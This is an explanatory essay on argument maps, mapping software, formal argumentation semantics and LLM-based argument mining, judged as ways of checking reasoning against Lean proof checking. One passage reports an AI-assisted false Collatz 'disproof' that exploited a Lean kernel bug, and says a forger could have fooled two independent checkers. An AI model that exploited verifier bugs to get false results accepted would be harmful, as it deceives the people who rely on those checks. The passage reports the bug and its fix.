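# Argument mapping and structured debate platforms as checkers of reasoning

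## What an argument map is and what checking reasoning requires

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning. Each box holds one statement, and lines between the boxes show which statements are reasons for or against others. Logicians and lawyers drew these diagrams by hand long before there was software for it. Since the 1980s, programmers have built dozens of mapping tools, along with websites that sort public debates into linked claims and formal systems that compute which arguments can be accepted given the arguments against them.

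A program can check whether a suitably written mathematical proof holds. Nobody has an equivalent for an argument about traffic policy, but many people who worked on argument mapping hoped that laying such an argument out in boxes would at least expose its errors to anyone who looked. That hope has returned now that AI systems write long, fluent arguments faster than people can assess them.

### The parts of a map

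The basic unit of an argument map is the claim, a single statement that someone can accept or reject. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder write in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* that a claim should make one point, form a complete sentence, be precise enough to be true or false, and contain no words that mark a step of reasoning, such as "because" or "therefore". If a student types into one box that the poor outvote the rich because there are more of them, the box contains two claims and an inference, so it should be split into two boxes joined by a line. A question or a command cannot go into a box because neither can be true or false.

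A premise is a claim that someone offers as a reason for another claim, the conclusion. The line from premise to conclusion stands for support. A line can also stand for attack, where one claim gives a reason against another. Here is a small map with both kinds of line:

- Conclusion: The city should close the high street to cars.
  - Reason for the conclusion: Closure will raise shop takings.
    - Objection to that reason: Drivers will shop at the retail park instead.
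      - Reply to that objection: A trial closure showed no fall in visits.

It is easiest to read from the bottom. If the trial really showed no fall in visits, the worry about the retail park loses its force and the point about takings recovers. If the trial was badly run, the worry stands, and the map contains no other reason for closing the street. (Argumentation frameworks turn this kind of reading into a computation.)

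Losing its only reason would not make the conclusion false, though. Someone might add a separate reason, such as that closure will cut exhaust fumes, which doesn't depend on the retail park. Davies and colleagues report that students reading a debate in prose often miss this point, and instead count the blunders on each side and decide that the side with more must be wrong. A map makes it easier to see that removing a bad reason doesn't affect the good ones.

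The point about takings also needs another premise to support the conclusion, namely that the city should do what raises takings. That premise is unstated. It is also a co-premise, meaning a claim that supports the conclusion only together with another. Reed, Walton and Macagno, in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, call premises "linked" if they need each other and "convergent" if they work separately. "Socrates is human" and "All humans are mortal" are linked, because neither supports "Socrates is mortal" without the other. Socrates's courage in the face of death and his lifelong pondering of value are convergent, because each separately supports the claim that he was a great man.

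Davies and colleagues teach as a golden rule that every argument has at least two co-premises, though they add that many of the tacit ones are too trivial to state. The tacit premise in the high-street argument is not trivial. A resident who cares mainly about bus routes could accept every box on the map and still reject the conclusion, because she disagrees with the unstated premise.

Reed and colleagues describe a distinction that the philosopher John Pollock drew between attacking a conclusion and attacking the step that leads to it. Suppose an object looks red and someone concludes that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the ground for that inference, but gives no reason to think the object is some other colour, since a red object would also look red under the lamp.

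The reply about the trial closure could work in either way. Visits may have held up because drivers kept coming, in which case the objection is false. Or drivers may have gone to the retail park and been replaced by people on foot, in which case the objection is true but weakens the claim less than it seemed to. A single line between two boxes represents both readings the same way. The trial also measured visits, while the claim is about takings, and a visitor on foot may spend less than a driver with a car boot to fill. Mapping makes these gaps easier to spot by giving each claim its own box, but a person still has to spot them.

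### Three tests of a checker

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of reasoning and passes three tests:

- Independence: its verdict does not depend on the author, so the same argument gets the same answer whoever wrote it and however badly they want it accepted.
- Cost: it takes less effort than producing the argument did.
- Correctness: its verdicts track whether the reasoning is actually right.

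Each of these requirements is easy to meet if the others are ignored. Tossing a coin is independent and takes little effort, but it is right only by chance. Trusting an author with a good reputation also takes little effort and is often correct, but the verdict rests entirely on who the author is. A referee who repeats a whole study may well be independent and correct, but few readers have the time or resources to do the same.

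Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, meets all three requirements. The check is independent of how people or programs find a proof, because a small core program, the kernel, examines only the finished proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, the kernel does nothing except check proofs, so faults in the tools that find them do not threaten the result. Checking is also fast enough to be practical. On Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for these checkers, the official one takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean's users have spent years writing, and the fastest rival takes about one minute. The official checker also accepted all 150 of the bench's valid proofs and rejected all 97 of its invalid ones.

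A recent case shows that checking a proof can take far less work than producing it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof followed months of expert-guided work and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, without a written version for people to read. A day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib confirmed that this code does prove the Riemann hypothesis in the form Mathlib gives it. They did not have to understand the proof to do so, and Torres notes that the checks do not explain why it works.

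Lean can accept a false proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The argument was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the release note for the repair, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running several independently written kernels on the same proof. However, this protection can also fail. An independent checker called nanoda did not share this bug, but Kumar showed that a forger could have fooled both checkers by combining it with a separate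 bug in nanoda. The episode weakens the claim that Lean's verdicts are correct but does not refute it, because programmers could locate the error exactly and remove it for everyone.

Another limit, which is permanent, is that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference). Somebody has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and judge whether it matches the question people were asking. This can be manageable for a theorem, but it is most of the difficulty for a claim like "the city should close the high street to cars", because nobody has a formal definition of what a city should do.

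### What a map leaves open

A reader has to judge the reasoning in an argument map, because the map alone does not evaluate it. Strictly speaking, the map therefore leaves all three tests open, though some more than others. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that mapping software checks neither whether an argument is valid nor what users put in the boxes. A user could place "The moon is made of cheese" beneath "Closure will raise shop takings" as a reason, and the program would draw a line between them.

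A reader who is not the author brings some independence, but the author chose what went on the map, and a planner keen on closure might have left out the retail park. How long the reader's work takes depends on the argument. Following four boxes takes a minute, but finding out in which month the trial closure ran, and who counted the visits, could easily take longer than drawing the map did.

Argument maps fall furthest short on correctness, because no rule connects the structure of a map to the truth of its conclusion. Part of the problem is that the claims a map rests on can be disputed. Davies and colleagues advise students to end each line of reasoning in a source that people will accept without further argument, such as a statistic or an expert's opinion, but they concede that any such endpoint is provisional and depends on context. An ordinary Lean proof rests on at most three standard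 axioms, which are the same for everybody, whereas the high-street map rests on a trial closure that any shopkeeper can dispute.

### The user, the argument and the outsider

A mapping tool can fall well short of being a checker and still improve the user's reasoning, the document she writes, or a reader's ability to judge it. A council planner who maps her arguments for a year may come to reason better, even without the software. Her memo on the high street may also be better because mapping led her to address the retail-park objection, whether or not she has learned anything lasting. The map may also help a councillor who had no part in the memo decide whether its case is sound.

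The person, the argument and the outsider's judgment need not improve together. A tool that makes every memo look orderly could improve the planner's prose while making it harder for the councillor to pick out the bad memos, since untidiness used to be a clue. Evidence about one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the others. Davies and colleagues cite large gains in critical-thinking scores from mapping courses, which is evidence about the people who took the courses. They also hold that maps make students' reasoning easier to mark, because the teacher can see what each student had in mind. The teacher's position is closer to the councillor's, but a teacher usually knows the subject and set the exercise. Van Gelder, a co-author of the chapter, developed the mapping program whose features it uses to illustrate the method.

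Checking, in the sense of the three tests, concerns only the outsider.

### From Whately's tree to Rationale

The inventors of argument diagrams meant them to help different people. Reed and colleagues trace the idea to Richard Whately, an English logician and Archbishop of Dublin, who published the textbook *Elements of Logic* in 1826. Whately told students to find an argument's conclusion, ask on what grounds the author asserts it, and then ask the same about those grounds. He drew the result as a tree with "Ultimate Conclusion" at its root. The diagram was a teaching device, and few people adopted it.

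From 1913, John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, published charts for use in trials that showed all the evidence in a case and marked how strongly each item supported the next. In one chart, about a suspected poisoning, a man in apparent health died within three hours of drinking whiskey, which supports the claim that he died of poison. However, he had often suffered from colic and might have died of that. Against the colic explanation, witnesses had seen leg cramps and clenched teeth, which an expert attributed to strychnine. Like the high-street map, the chart contains a reason, an objection to it, and an objection to that objection. Lawyers knew of the charts through Wigmore's other work, but the method never entered mainstream practice.

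Diagrams returned to logic teaching in 1950, when the philosopher Monroe Beardsley drew numbered circles and joined them with arrows. His scheme, like Wigmore's, had no way to question the arrow itself. Stephen Toulmin provided one in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He used the name "warrant" for whatever licenses the step from a fact to a conclusion. If we conclude that a man is presumably British because he was born in Bermuda, the warrant is a law about nationality. Toulmin's model also includes the warrant's own backing, a qualifier such as "presumably", and exceptions that would defeat the conclusion. In the high-street argument, the warrant is roughly the unstated premise that the city should do what raises takings. In 1973, Stephen Thomas added linked premises to Beardsley's diagrams, which gave unstated premises a natural place.

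In 1970 the planners Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described issue-based information systems, or IBIS, to help committees and public agencies with tangled problems. An IBIS record begins with a question instead of a conclusion. Under "What should happen to traffic in the high street?" it would list positions, such as closing the street or making it one-way, and under each position the arguments for and against. The notation has no way to grade the arguments. The first such systems ran on paper. In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and colleagues built gIBIS, which put the network on a screen for teams designing software. The aim was to let a group see everything its members had raised and later trace how it reached a decision.

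The mapping software now used in classrooms grew out of work by Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher, and his colleagues. Their 1990s program, Reason!Able, had two successors, bCisive for business decisions and Rationale for general argument mapping. On paper, people had usually drawn numbers and kept a separate key to what each number stood for. The software let them write whole sentences inside boxes and drag the boxes around until the structure looked right. Rationale also marks different kinds of evidence with icons, and it uses green for reasons, red for objections and orange for objections to objections. The high-street map would have its takings in green, its retail park in red and its trial closure in orange. The person drawing the map would type in every sentence.

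## Turning prose into a map

Anyone mapping an argument first has to decide which parts of the text belong on the map and how those parts relate to each other. This is often hard to tell from prose, because writers repeat themselves, skip premises they think are obvious, and sometimes never state the conclusion.

Davies and colleagues teach students an eight-step procedure and try it on a passage like those on a newspaper's letters page. The passage begins, "Dogs fetch balls and cats don't, so you can play with dogs." The writer asks who could disagree with that, then continues, "You can't play with cats, of course. They are too stuck up." The last line is "Dogs clearly make better pets."

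### Two maps of one letter

The mapper first picks out the claims and drops rhetorical questions and filler such as "of course". The mapper then rewords any claim that wouldn't make sense alone in its box, changing "They are too stuck up" to "Cats are too stuck up" and adding "than cats" to the end of the last line.

The next step is to find the conclusion. Davies and colleagues tell students to ask what the point of the passage is, which here is the last line. Words like "so" and "therefore" are unreliable clues. In the letter, "so" introduces only an intermediate conclusion, that you can play with dogs. In "Sally was hungry, so that's why she is eating a sandwich", it introduces an explanation, and there is no argument to map. Sometimes the conclusion is unstated. One burger chain's slogan was that bigger burgers are better and that its burgers are bigger, so the mapper has to add the conclusion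 that its burgers are better.

To find co-premises, students take each claim and ask whether the conclusion could still follow without it. The answer can differ for two claims in the same group. Suppose someone argues for a holiday in Rome because they could visit relatives and a visit is overdue. The overdue visit is a reason to choose Rome only if the relatives can be visited from there, but the chance to see them is some reason to go even if no visit is due. A map that puts both claims in one group doesn't show that only one of them depends on the other.

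Critical Thinking Skills BV's *Argument Mapping* (2013), a rule sheet for users of Rationale, gives two rules that help find unstated premises. Under the Rabbit Rule, every term in the conclusion must appear somewhere in the premises, because nobody can pull a rabbit out of an empty hat. Under the Holding Hands Rule, any term in a premise that is missing from the conclusion must appear in another premise. In "Fred eats fish all the time, so Fred likes fish", the missing premise has to connect eating fish all the time to liking fish, so it must be something like "People who eat fish all the time like fish". The procedure is almost mechanical, and it works even if the resulting premise is false, for example because some people eat fish all the time only when little else is available.

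Applying the rules to the letter gives the unstated premise "Pets you can play with make better pets than those you can't". Davies and colleagues note that elderly or infirm people may prefer a docile animal, which is an objection to this premise. The mapper can't attach the objection until the premise has its own box.

In outline, their map looks like this:

- Conclusion: Dogs make better pets than cats.
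  - Reason: You can play with dogs but not with cats.
    - Reason for that: Dogs fetch balls and cats don't.
  - Co-premise (unstated): Pets you can play with make better pets than those you can't.

They merge the two claims about playing because both make the same point, and they leave the remark about cats being stuck up off their list of claims. But that remark comes straight after "You can't play with cats", just where a writer would put a reason. Another mapper could reasonably keep it:

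- Conclusion: Dogs make better pets than cats.
  - Reason: You can play with dogs.
    - Reason for that: Dogs fetch balls.
  - Co-premise: You can't play with cats.
    - Reason for that: Cats don't fetch balls.
    - Separate reason for that: Cats are too stuck up.
  - Co-premise (unstated): Pets you can play with make better pets than those you can't.

Suppose readers reply that their cats fetch balls. On the first map, this removes the only reason for the claim about playing, which leaves the case for dogs unsupported. On the second, the claim that you can't play with cats loses one reason but keeps another. Whether the reply defeats the argument therefore depends on which map the mapper chose, and the wording of the original letter fits both.

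### What each tool requires

Mapping programs differ in how many of these decisions they require users to make. In Rationale, a user who adds a box must say whether it is a reason or an objection, and whether it joins an existing premise or stands alone. MindMup, a free web tool, has an argument mode that also uses reasons and objections, and MindMup's *How to Style Argument Maps* explains how to give the two different colours. Participants in a University of Melbourne (2023) workshop used MindMup to map short arguments about rats, school uniforms and drug legalisation.

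Compendium, a free program for recording meetings, grew out of Conklin's gIBIS and keeps the IBIS layout of questions, ideas, pros and cons. If the question were "Which pet should we get?", a pro for the dog might be that it plays, and a con for the cat that it is stuck-up. A user can easily record these points while people are talking. But the user can list fetching and playing as separate pros without saying that one is the reason for the other, and nothing prompts anyone to look for the unstated premise.

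Chris Reed and Glenn Rowe released Araucaria at the University of Dundee in 2001. The user loads a text, highlights passages to create boxes, and drags premises onto conclusions, so every box made from the text stays linked to the author's own words. The user can also label a step with an argument scheme, a named pattern of reasoning that comes with critical questions. One scheme covers reasoning from a symptom to its cause, as when someone concludes from a dark room that the bulb must be broken. Its critical question is whether something else could have caused the symptom, so the obvious check is whether the other lights in the flat have gone off too.

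Of the three designs, the schemes come closest to checking, because they give the user a list of the ways each kind of argument tends to fail. A person still has to pick the right scheme and then look at the other lights. A richer vocabulary also gives mappers more to disagree about. Two mappers might agree that fetching balls supports the claim about playing but disagree about which scheme the argument falls under.

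### Marking a map against a stored answer

Students need to know whether their maps are right, but marking maps by hand takes time and expertise. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that marked students' maps in a critical-thinking course at Monash University.

The student reads a short argument, selects the sentence she takes to be the conclusion and clicks "Conclusion". If she is right, a green tick appears and the sentence moves into a box. She then looks for the premises. In one exercise, about wealth and democracy, the first premise is that wealth is the basis of political power and the second is that true democracy depends on an equal distribution of power. The two premises support the conclusion only when combined, so a student who places the second beneath the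 first, as a reason for it, gets a red cross.

The program can do this because a lecturer has already recorded the role each stretch of text plays in the argument. The lecturer does this in a companion program, and a set of eight to ten maps typically takes no more than a few hours. The student's program gives feedback by comparing the student's selection with the lecturer's record. For the same reason, students cannot put claims into their own words, and they choose unstated premises from a multiple-choice list.

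If a lecturer had stored the first map of the pets letter, a student who drew the second would get a red cross for a defensible reading. Butchart and colleagues acknowledge that there is often more than one correct way to map an argument, and that students who compare their work with a model answer may therefore not know which differences matter. Their own program avoids this confusion by accepting only one answer.

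A planner's new memo has no stored answer. Somebody would have to map it before the program could mark anyone else's map, and the marks would show only how closely the second person agreed with the first. Butchart and colleagues suggest one check that would need no answer key. If users rated how likely each claim was, the program could flag a conclusion rated "definitely true" that rests on a premise rated only "probably true". That would catch some careless ratings, but it is too strict when a conclusion has several independent reasons, because three witnesses who are each probably right can together leave very little doubt.

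### How far people agree

Untrained readers are poor at identifying the claims and reasons in a text. Davies (2012) cites a study of 76 students in which only 30% could identify both and tell them apart. Many mistook a counterclaim for the main claim.

Better evidence on agreement comes from argument mining, the field that builds programs to extract arguments from text. Its researchers need corpora, large collections of passages that people have already labelled. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by luck:

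kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The UKP corpus contains more than 25,000 sentences on eight disputed topics, including abortion and nuclear energy. Seven crowd workers labelled each sentence as an argument for, an argument against, or no argument. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) gives a kappa of 0.723 for these labels, just above the common reliability threshold of 0.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Slightly over half of the sentences contain no argument, so two people labelling at random in the corpus's proportions would agree about 41% of the time. A kappa of 0.723 therefore corresponds to roughly 84% raw agreement, or disagreement on about one sentence in six.

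These workers had an easy version of the task. The topic was fixed, someone had already split the text into sentences, and the workers didn't have to link one claim to another. Links are harder to assess. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently score machine-drawn maps of short textbook arguments from one to three. The annotators gave the same score 80% of the time on whether the map had grouped premises correctly, and 95% of the time on unstated premises. Both figures probably make the annotators look more reliable than they are. Nearly every map scored close to the maximum, so matching scores were likely, and it is easier to accept someone else's map than to draw the same one independently. For example, a fair-minded annotator could give full marks to either map of the pets letter.

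### The cost of mapping a whole debate

A short letter takes a few minutes to map, but a public controversy can take years of work. The Society Library, an American nonprofit, mapped the debate over whether to keep open Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that the map holds 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references, ranging from seismic safety hearings to activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, roughly 1.4 hours per item, or around four years for one person working full time. The map was still unfinished and messy when the grant ran out.

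Those hours include finding and reading the sources, which anyone studying the debate seriously would have to do anyway. They also reflect an ambitious notation, with more than 20 kinds of link between items. Even so, putting claims on the map with their sources took 1.4 hours per claim, and someone who wants to know whether the plant would survive an earthquake still has to weigh the claims against each other. Judged by the effort it takes, a hand-made map on this scale does badly as a checker, unless enough people use it to justify the work. Joyce expects that they will, and compares the map to a library. She writes that the Society Library now uses AI to build maps ten times the size.

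### What language models have changed

Before large language models, argument-mining programs needed thousands of labelled examples and performed poorly on text unlike their training data. A current model can attempt the whole procedure from written instructions. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that follows nearly the same steps as a student. It prompts a model to list the claims, merge duplicates, rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, and pick the conclusion. It then works down from the conclusion, prompting the model for the premises of each claim. Finally, it uses further prompts to identify which premises are linked, supply unstated ones, and separate objections to a claim from objections to an inference.

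One test passage argues that a teacher will have to pass every student, because those who fail would drop out and the college's board does not want to lose their fees. The system added two unstated premises, that the board would take steps to stop those students failing and that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities.

On 42 arguments from a textbook, the system found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. Where its map and the textbook's shared at least two claims, about 81% of the links matched. Maps of the same passage also varied considerably between runs.

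Other results look better or worse depending on what the test counts as correct. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, trained GPT-4.1 on part of a corpus of student essays and tested it on the rest. They report an F1 score of 94.44 for finding the argumentative parts of each essay. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. This score counts each word separately, so the model gets most of the credit for a claim even if it starts two words late. When only exact matches count, the score falls to 86.97. Neither score measures whether the model can tell a premise from a conclusion, because the test merged the two.

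Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on the same collection of essays and scored 33 for exact matches. Most of the gap between their system and Cakar and Kristensson's model probably comes from training. Cakar and Kristensson's model had seen hundreds of examples of where this corpus's annotators start and end a claim, while Pirozelli's had only general instructions. An exact-match score therefore largely measures how well a program has learned one group's conventions, and 33 understates the quality of a system whose textbook maps satisfied two human judges.

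Cakar and Kristensson tested how well the model finds links between claims, using a corpus of very short texts with the claims already identified. The model had to say whether one claim supported another, attacked it or was unrelated, and it scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About half of the test pairs were linked, but very few are in a real document, so a larger share of the links it draws there would be false. A text with ten claims has 90 ordered pairs and perhaps nine genuine links. The model wrongly linked about 17% of the unrelated pairs in the test. At that rate, it would draw around 14 false links in the ten-claim text, alongside about seven true ones.

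Newer models do better on simpler tasks. Pietroń and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled 78% of UKP sentences correctly, up from 68.5% for an earlier system that combined two models. On a collection from debate websites, where it only had to choose between for and against, it reached 91.9%. It still missed implicit criticism, and its answers shifted with the wording of the prompt. Human labellers often disagreed on UKP, so even a perfect score there may not mean much. All of these tests used models that have since been surpassed, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. A first draft of a map no longer takes 1.4 hours of somebody's time for each claim.

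### An accurate map of a bad argument

If a second letter to the newspaper repeated the first with "dogs" and "cats" swapped, it would say that cats fetch balls and dogs don't, that dogs are too stuck up to play with, and that cats make better pets. A good extraction program would draw the same map with the labels swapped and earn the same score. The two letters cannot both be right, but every box and link would be correct in both maps, because the maps are judged only on whether they match what the writer wrote.

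Pirozelli and colleagues' judges scored each map on whether it added anything that the text did not support, so a program that corrected the false claim about cats would lose marks. This rule is sensible for extraction, and it means that the map has to preserve the author's mistakes.

Assessing an argument is a separate task from extracting it, and models seem to be worse at it. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.597 on extracting arguments and 0.477 on judging their quality. Larger models had less of an advantage on quality than on extraction. The scores are only roughly comparable, since the tasks differ in how many labels a model has to choose between. The quality scores also measure agreement with human raters on questions such as whether a claim needed rewording or which of two arguments was better, so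 a model could get a perfect score while sharing all the raters' mistakes.

Supplying unstated premises can make a weak argument look stronger. In the passage about the teacher, the step from the board's wish for fees to a pass for every student has an obvious gap. The system filled it with the premise that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities, so the conclusion follows on the finished map. To find out whether that premise is true, a reader would need to ask someone at the college.

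## Working out which arguments stand

A reader of the high-street map still has to work out which of its arguments survive the objections to them. The computer scientist Dung (1995) showed how to calculate this in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung started from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and looked for a definition of it that a program could apply.

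### Dung's frameworks

An argumentation framework is a pair (arguments, attacks), meaning a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. It contains nothing else, so a program working on a framework has no access to what the arguments say. An argument in this sense is also bigger than a claim on a map, because it includes a conclusion together with the premises for it. The map's lines of support disappear inside the arguments, which leaves three:

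- Takings: Closure will raise shop takings, so the city should close the high street.
- Retail park: Drivers will shop at the retail park instead, so closure will not raise takings.
- Trial: A trial closure showed no fall in visits, so drivers will not shop at the retail park instead.

Trial attacks Retail park, and Retail park attacks Takings. Dung's theory rests on three definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in the set attacks any argument in the set.
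- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

Takings and Retail park together are not conflict-free, because one attacks the other. Takings on its own is conflict-free but not admissible, because it does not attack Retail park in return. Takings and Trial together are admissible, as are Trial alone and the empty set, which has no members to defend.

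A semantics is a rule for choosing which arguments in a framework are jointly acceptable. Dung gives several. A preferred set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable set is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The grounded set is the most cautious choice, and a short procedure finds it:

1. Accept every argument that has no remaining attackers.
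2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks, and delete it.
3. Repeat until a round changes nothing, and leave whatever remains undecided.

On the high street, nothing attacks Trial, so the procedure accepts it and rejects Retail park. Takings then has no attackers left, so the next round accepts it too. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded set is what results from applying F again and again, starting with nothing:

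F(∅) = {Trial}
F({Trial}) = {Trial, Takings}
F({Trial, Takings}) = {Trial, Takings}

The set {Trial, Takings} is also the only preferred set and the only stable one. Dung proved that this always happens when no chain of attacks is infinite, which for a finite framework means the attacks never form a loop. The choice of semantics therefore makes no difference for an argument shaped like the high-street map.

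### Loops

Loops appear as soon as two sources contradict each other. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Alice said yesterday that she would be at the library today, so we can find her there. John said that she fell ill this morning. Two informants reply that John is a notorious liar, but one says he makes up stories about his mother Alice, and the other says he makes them up about his daughter Alice. Both replies attack John's report, but they also attack each other, because Alice cannot be both his mother and his daughter. Researchers call this pattern floating reinstatement.

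All four arguments now have attackers, with John's report attacking the library argument. The grounded procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, so it leaves all four undecided. There are two preferred sets, each containing the library argument and one informant's reply. Since the library argument is in both, a user who accepts whatever belongs to every preferred set (the "sceptical" reading) will look for Alice at the library. A user who accepts whatever belongs to at least one (the "credulous" reading) would also accept each informant's reply, though not both at once.

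It isn't obvious who is right. Whichever informant we believe, John is a liar, which favours going to the library. But at least one informant is wrong about something as basic as how John and Alice are related, so perhaps neither knows the family. The philosopher John Horty reported that most people he showed an example of this kind were suspicious of the conclusion, though he hadn't done a formal survey. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) quote him as a reason to run one in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*.

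Now suppose three informants, Carol, Dan and Erin, each say that John is a liar. Carol also says that nobody should trust Dan, Dan says that nobody should trust Erin, and Erin says that nobody should trust Carol. If we accept Carol's word, we have to discount Dan's. That leaves Erin's word standing, and Erin tells us to discount Carol's. No informant's word can be part of an admissible set, so the only preferred set is empty and there is no stable set.

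It seems odd that two quarrelling informants are enough to discredit John while three are not. CF2, a later semantics proposed by Baroni, Giacomin and Guida in 2005, avoids this by dropping the requirement that a set of arguments defend itself. It works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. At a loop, it picks as many arguments as it can without a conflict, deletes whatever they attack, and moves on. With three informants it can pick any one of them, but John's report is deleted in every case and the library argument stands.

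The verdicts on the library argument are:

| Replies to John's report | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Two that attack each other | Undecided | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Three that attack each other in a ring | Undecided | Undecided | No stable set | Accept |

CF2's answer looks sensible for informants but less so for other rings. Dung describes a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next one around the ring. Any two who marry will split up, because one of them would rather be with the third, who is free. Picking one argument from this ring would therefore mean picking a marriage that will soon fail. Dung uses the case to argue that a framework can lack a stable set without containing a mistake, because the problem may be in the situation it describes.

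Guillaume and colleagues write that formal argumentation, unlike classical logic, generally offers "multiple competing norms" instead of a single norm of correct reasoning. In *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, Dvořák and Dunne survey ten semantics. Dung wrote that nobody could formally prove his theory correct, and that only convincing examples could support it. Examples have not settled the matter because, as Rahwan and colleagues point out, one can often find another example with the same structure in which the favoured semantics gives a strange answer.

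Two programs that evaluate arguments can give different results about Alice without either having a bug, whereas if two Lean kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one of them has a bug.

### Where the attacks come from

Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given. The ASPIC+ framework, which Modgil and Prakken explain in their tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, constructs them from premises and rules that the user supplies. Some premises are axioms, which nothing can attack, and the others are ordinary premises, which might be false. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only create a presumption. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies one rule after another.

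Their running example concerns a man called John, this time a robbery suspect. We believe that he was in Holland Park this morning, and since Holland Park is in London, it follows strictly that he was in London. There are three ways to attack an argument in ASPIC+:

- Undermining attacks an ordinary premise. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which contradicts the premise that John was in Holland Park.
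- Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step. If we believe John was in the park because we saw him there, Jan's story now contradicts something we inferred, by the rule that our senses are usually accurate.
- Undercutting attacks the step itself. Jan is John's friend and has a reason to lie, so the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth doesn't apply to him. Pollock's red lamp is an attack of this kind.

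Nobody can attack the step from Holland Park to London, because it is strict. Anyone who doubts that John was in London has to attack an earlier part of the argument.

Araucaria's argument schemes also fit naturally into ASPIC+. Each scheme becomes a defeasible rule, and its critical questions point to possible attacks. In the high street example, somebody would have to write down the map's unstated premise as a rule before the program could construct the argument.

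Preferences between rules decide which attacks succeed, except for undercutting attacks, which succeed whatever the ranking. Suppose the retail-park objection rests on a rule of thumb that drivers go where parking is easy. The objection and the trial evidence then lead to contradictory conclusions by fallible steps, so each attacks the other, and the high street example has a loop. If the user ranks evidence from trials above rules of thumb, only the attack from the trial succeeds, so the loop disappears and all the semantics agree again.

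An argument can use several rules, so ranking the rules is not enough to rank the arguments. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in a university library. One rule says that snoring is misbehaviour, another that people who misbehave lose access, and a third that professors keep access. Suppose the rule about snoring is the weakest and the rule about losing access is the strongest. The "last-link" method compares only the final rule of each argument, so the professor loses access. The "weakest-link" method compares the weakest parts of each argument, including the premises. The rule about snoring is weaker than the rule about professors, and in the example the evidence that he snored is also weaker than the evidence that he is a professor, so he keeps access.

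Some researchers prefer the last-link answer here because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. But Modgil and Prakken give a second example with the same form. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scottish people presumably like whisky, but this person loves fitness, and fitness lovers presumably don't like whisky. Here the weakest-link answer seems better, because doubt about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to whether they like whisky. The form of an argument therefore isn't enough for a program to select the right method, and the user has to know whether the rules are about conduct or about facts.

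ASPIC+ does offer one guarantee that resembles a proof checker's. Modgil and Prakken proved that its accepted conclusions will be consistent with each other if the strict rules include their reversed forms, the axioms are consistent and the ranking of arguments meets certain conditions, although the conclusions can still all be false. To see why the reversed forms matter, suppose a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married, and he is also a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor. If the user writes the strict rule that married men are not bachelors but forgets the reverse, that bachelors are not married, the program can accept both that the man is a bachelor and that he isn't.

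### How long the calculation takes

The grounded procedure is fast. Every round except the last settles at least one argument, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of arguments. The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of arguments. A laptop could easily handle the 5,862 items on the Diablo Canyon map if they were arguments in a framework.

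Preferred semantics is harder, because there may be many sets to consider. For a framework with 5,862 arguments, the number of possible sets has 1,765 digits. Dvořák and Dunne report that deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete. Finding an admissible set that contains the argument may take a very long search, but a program can quickly check such a set once it is found.

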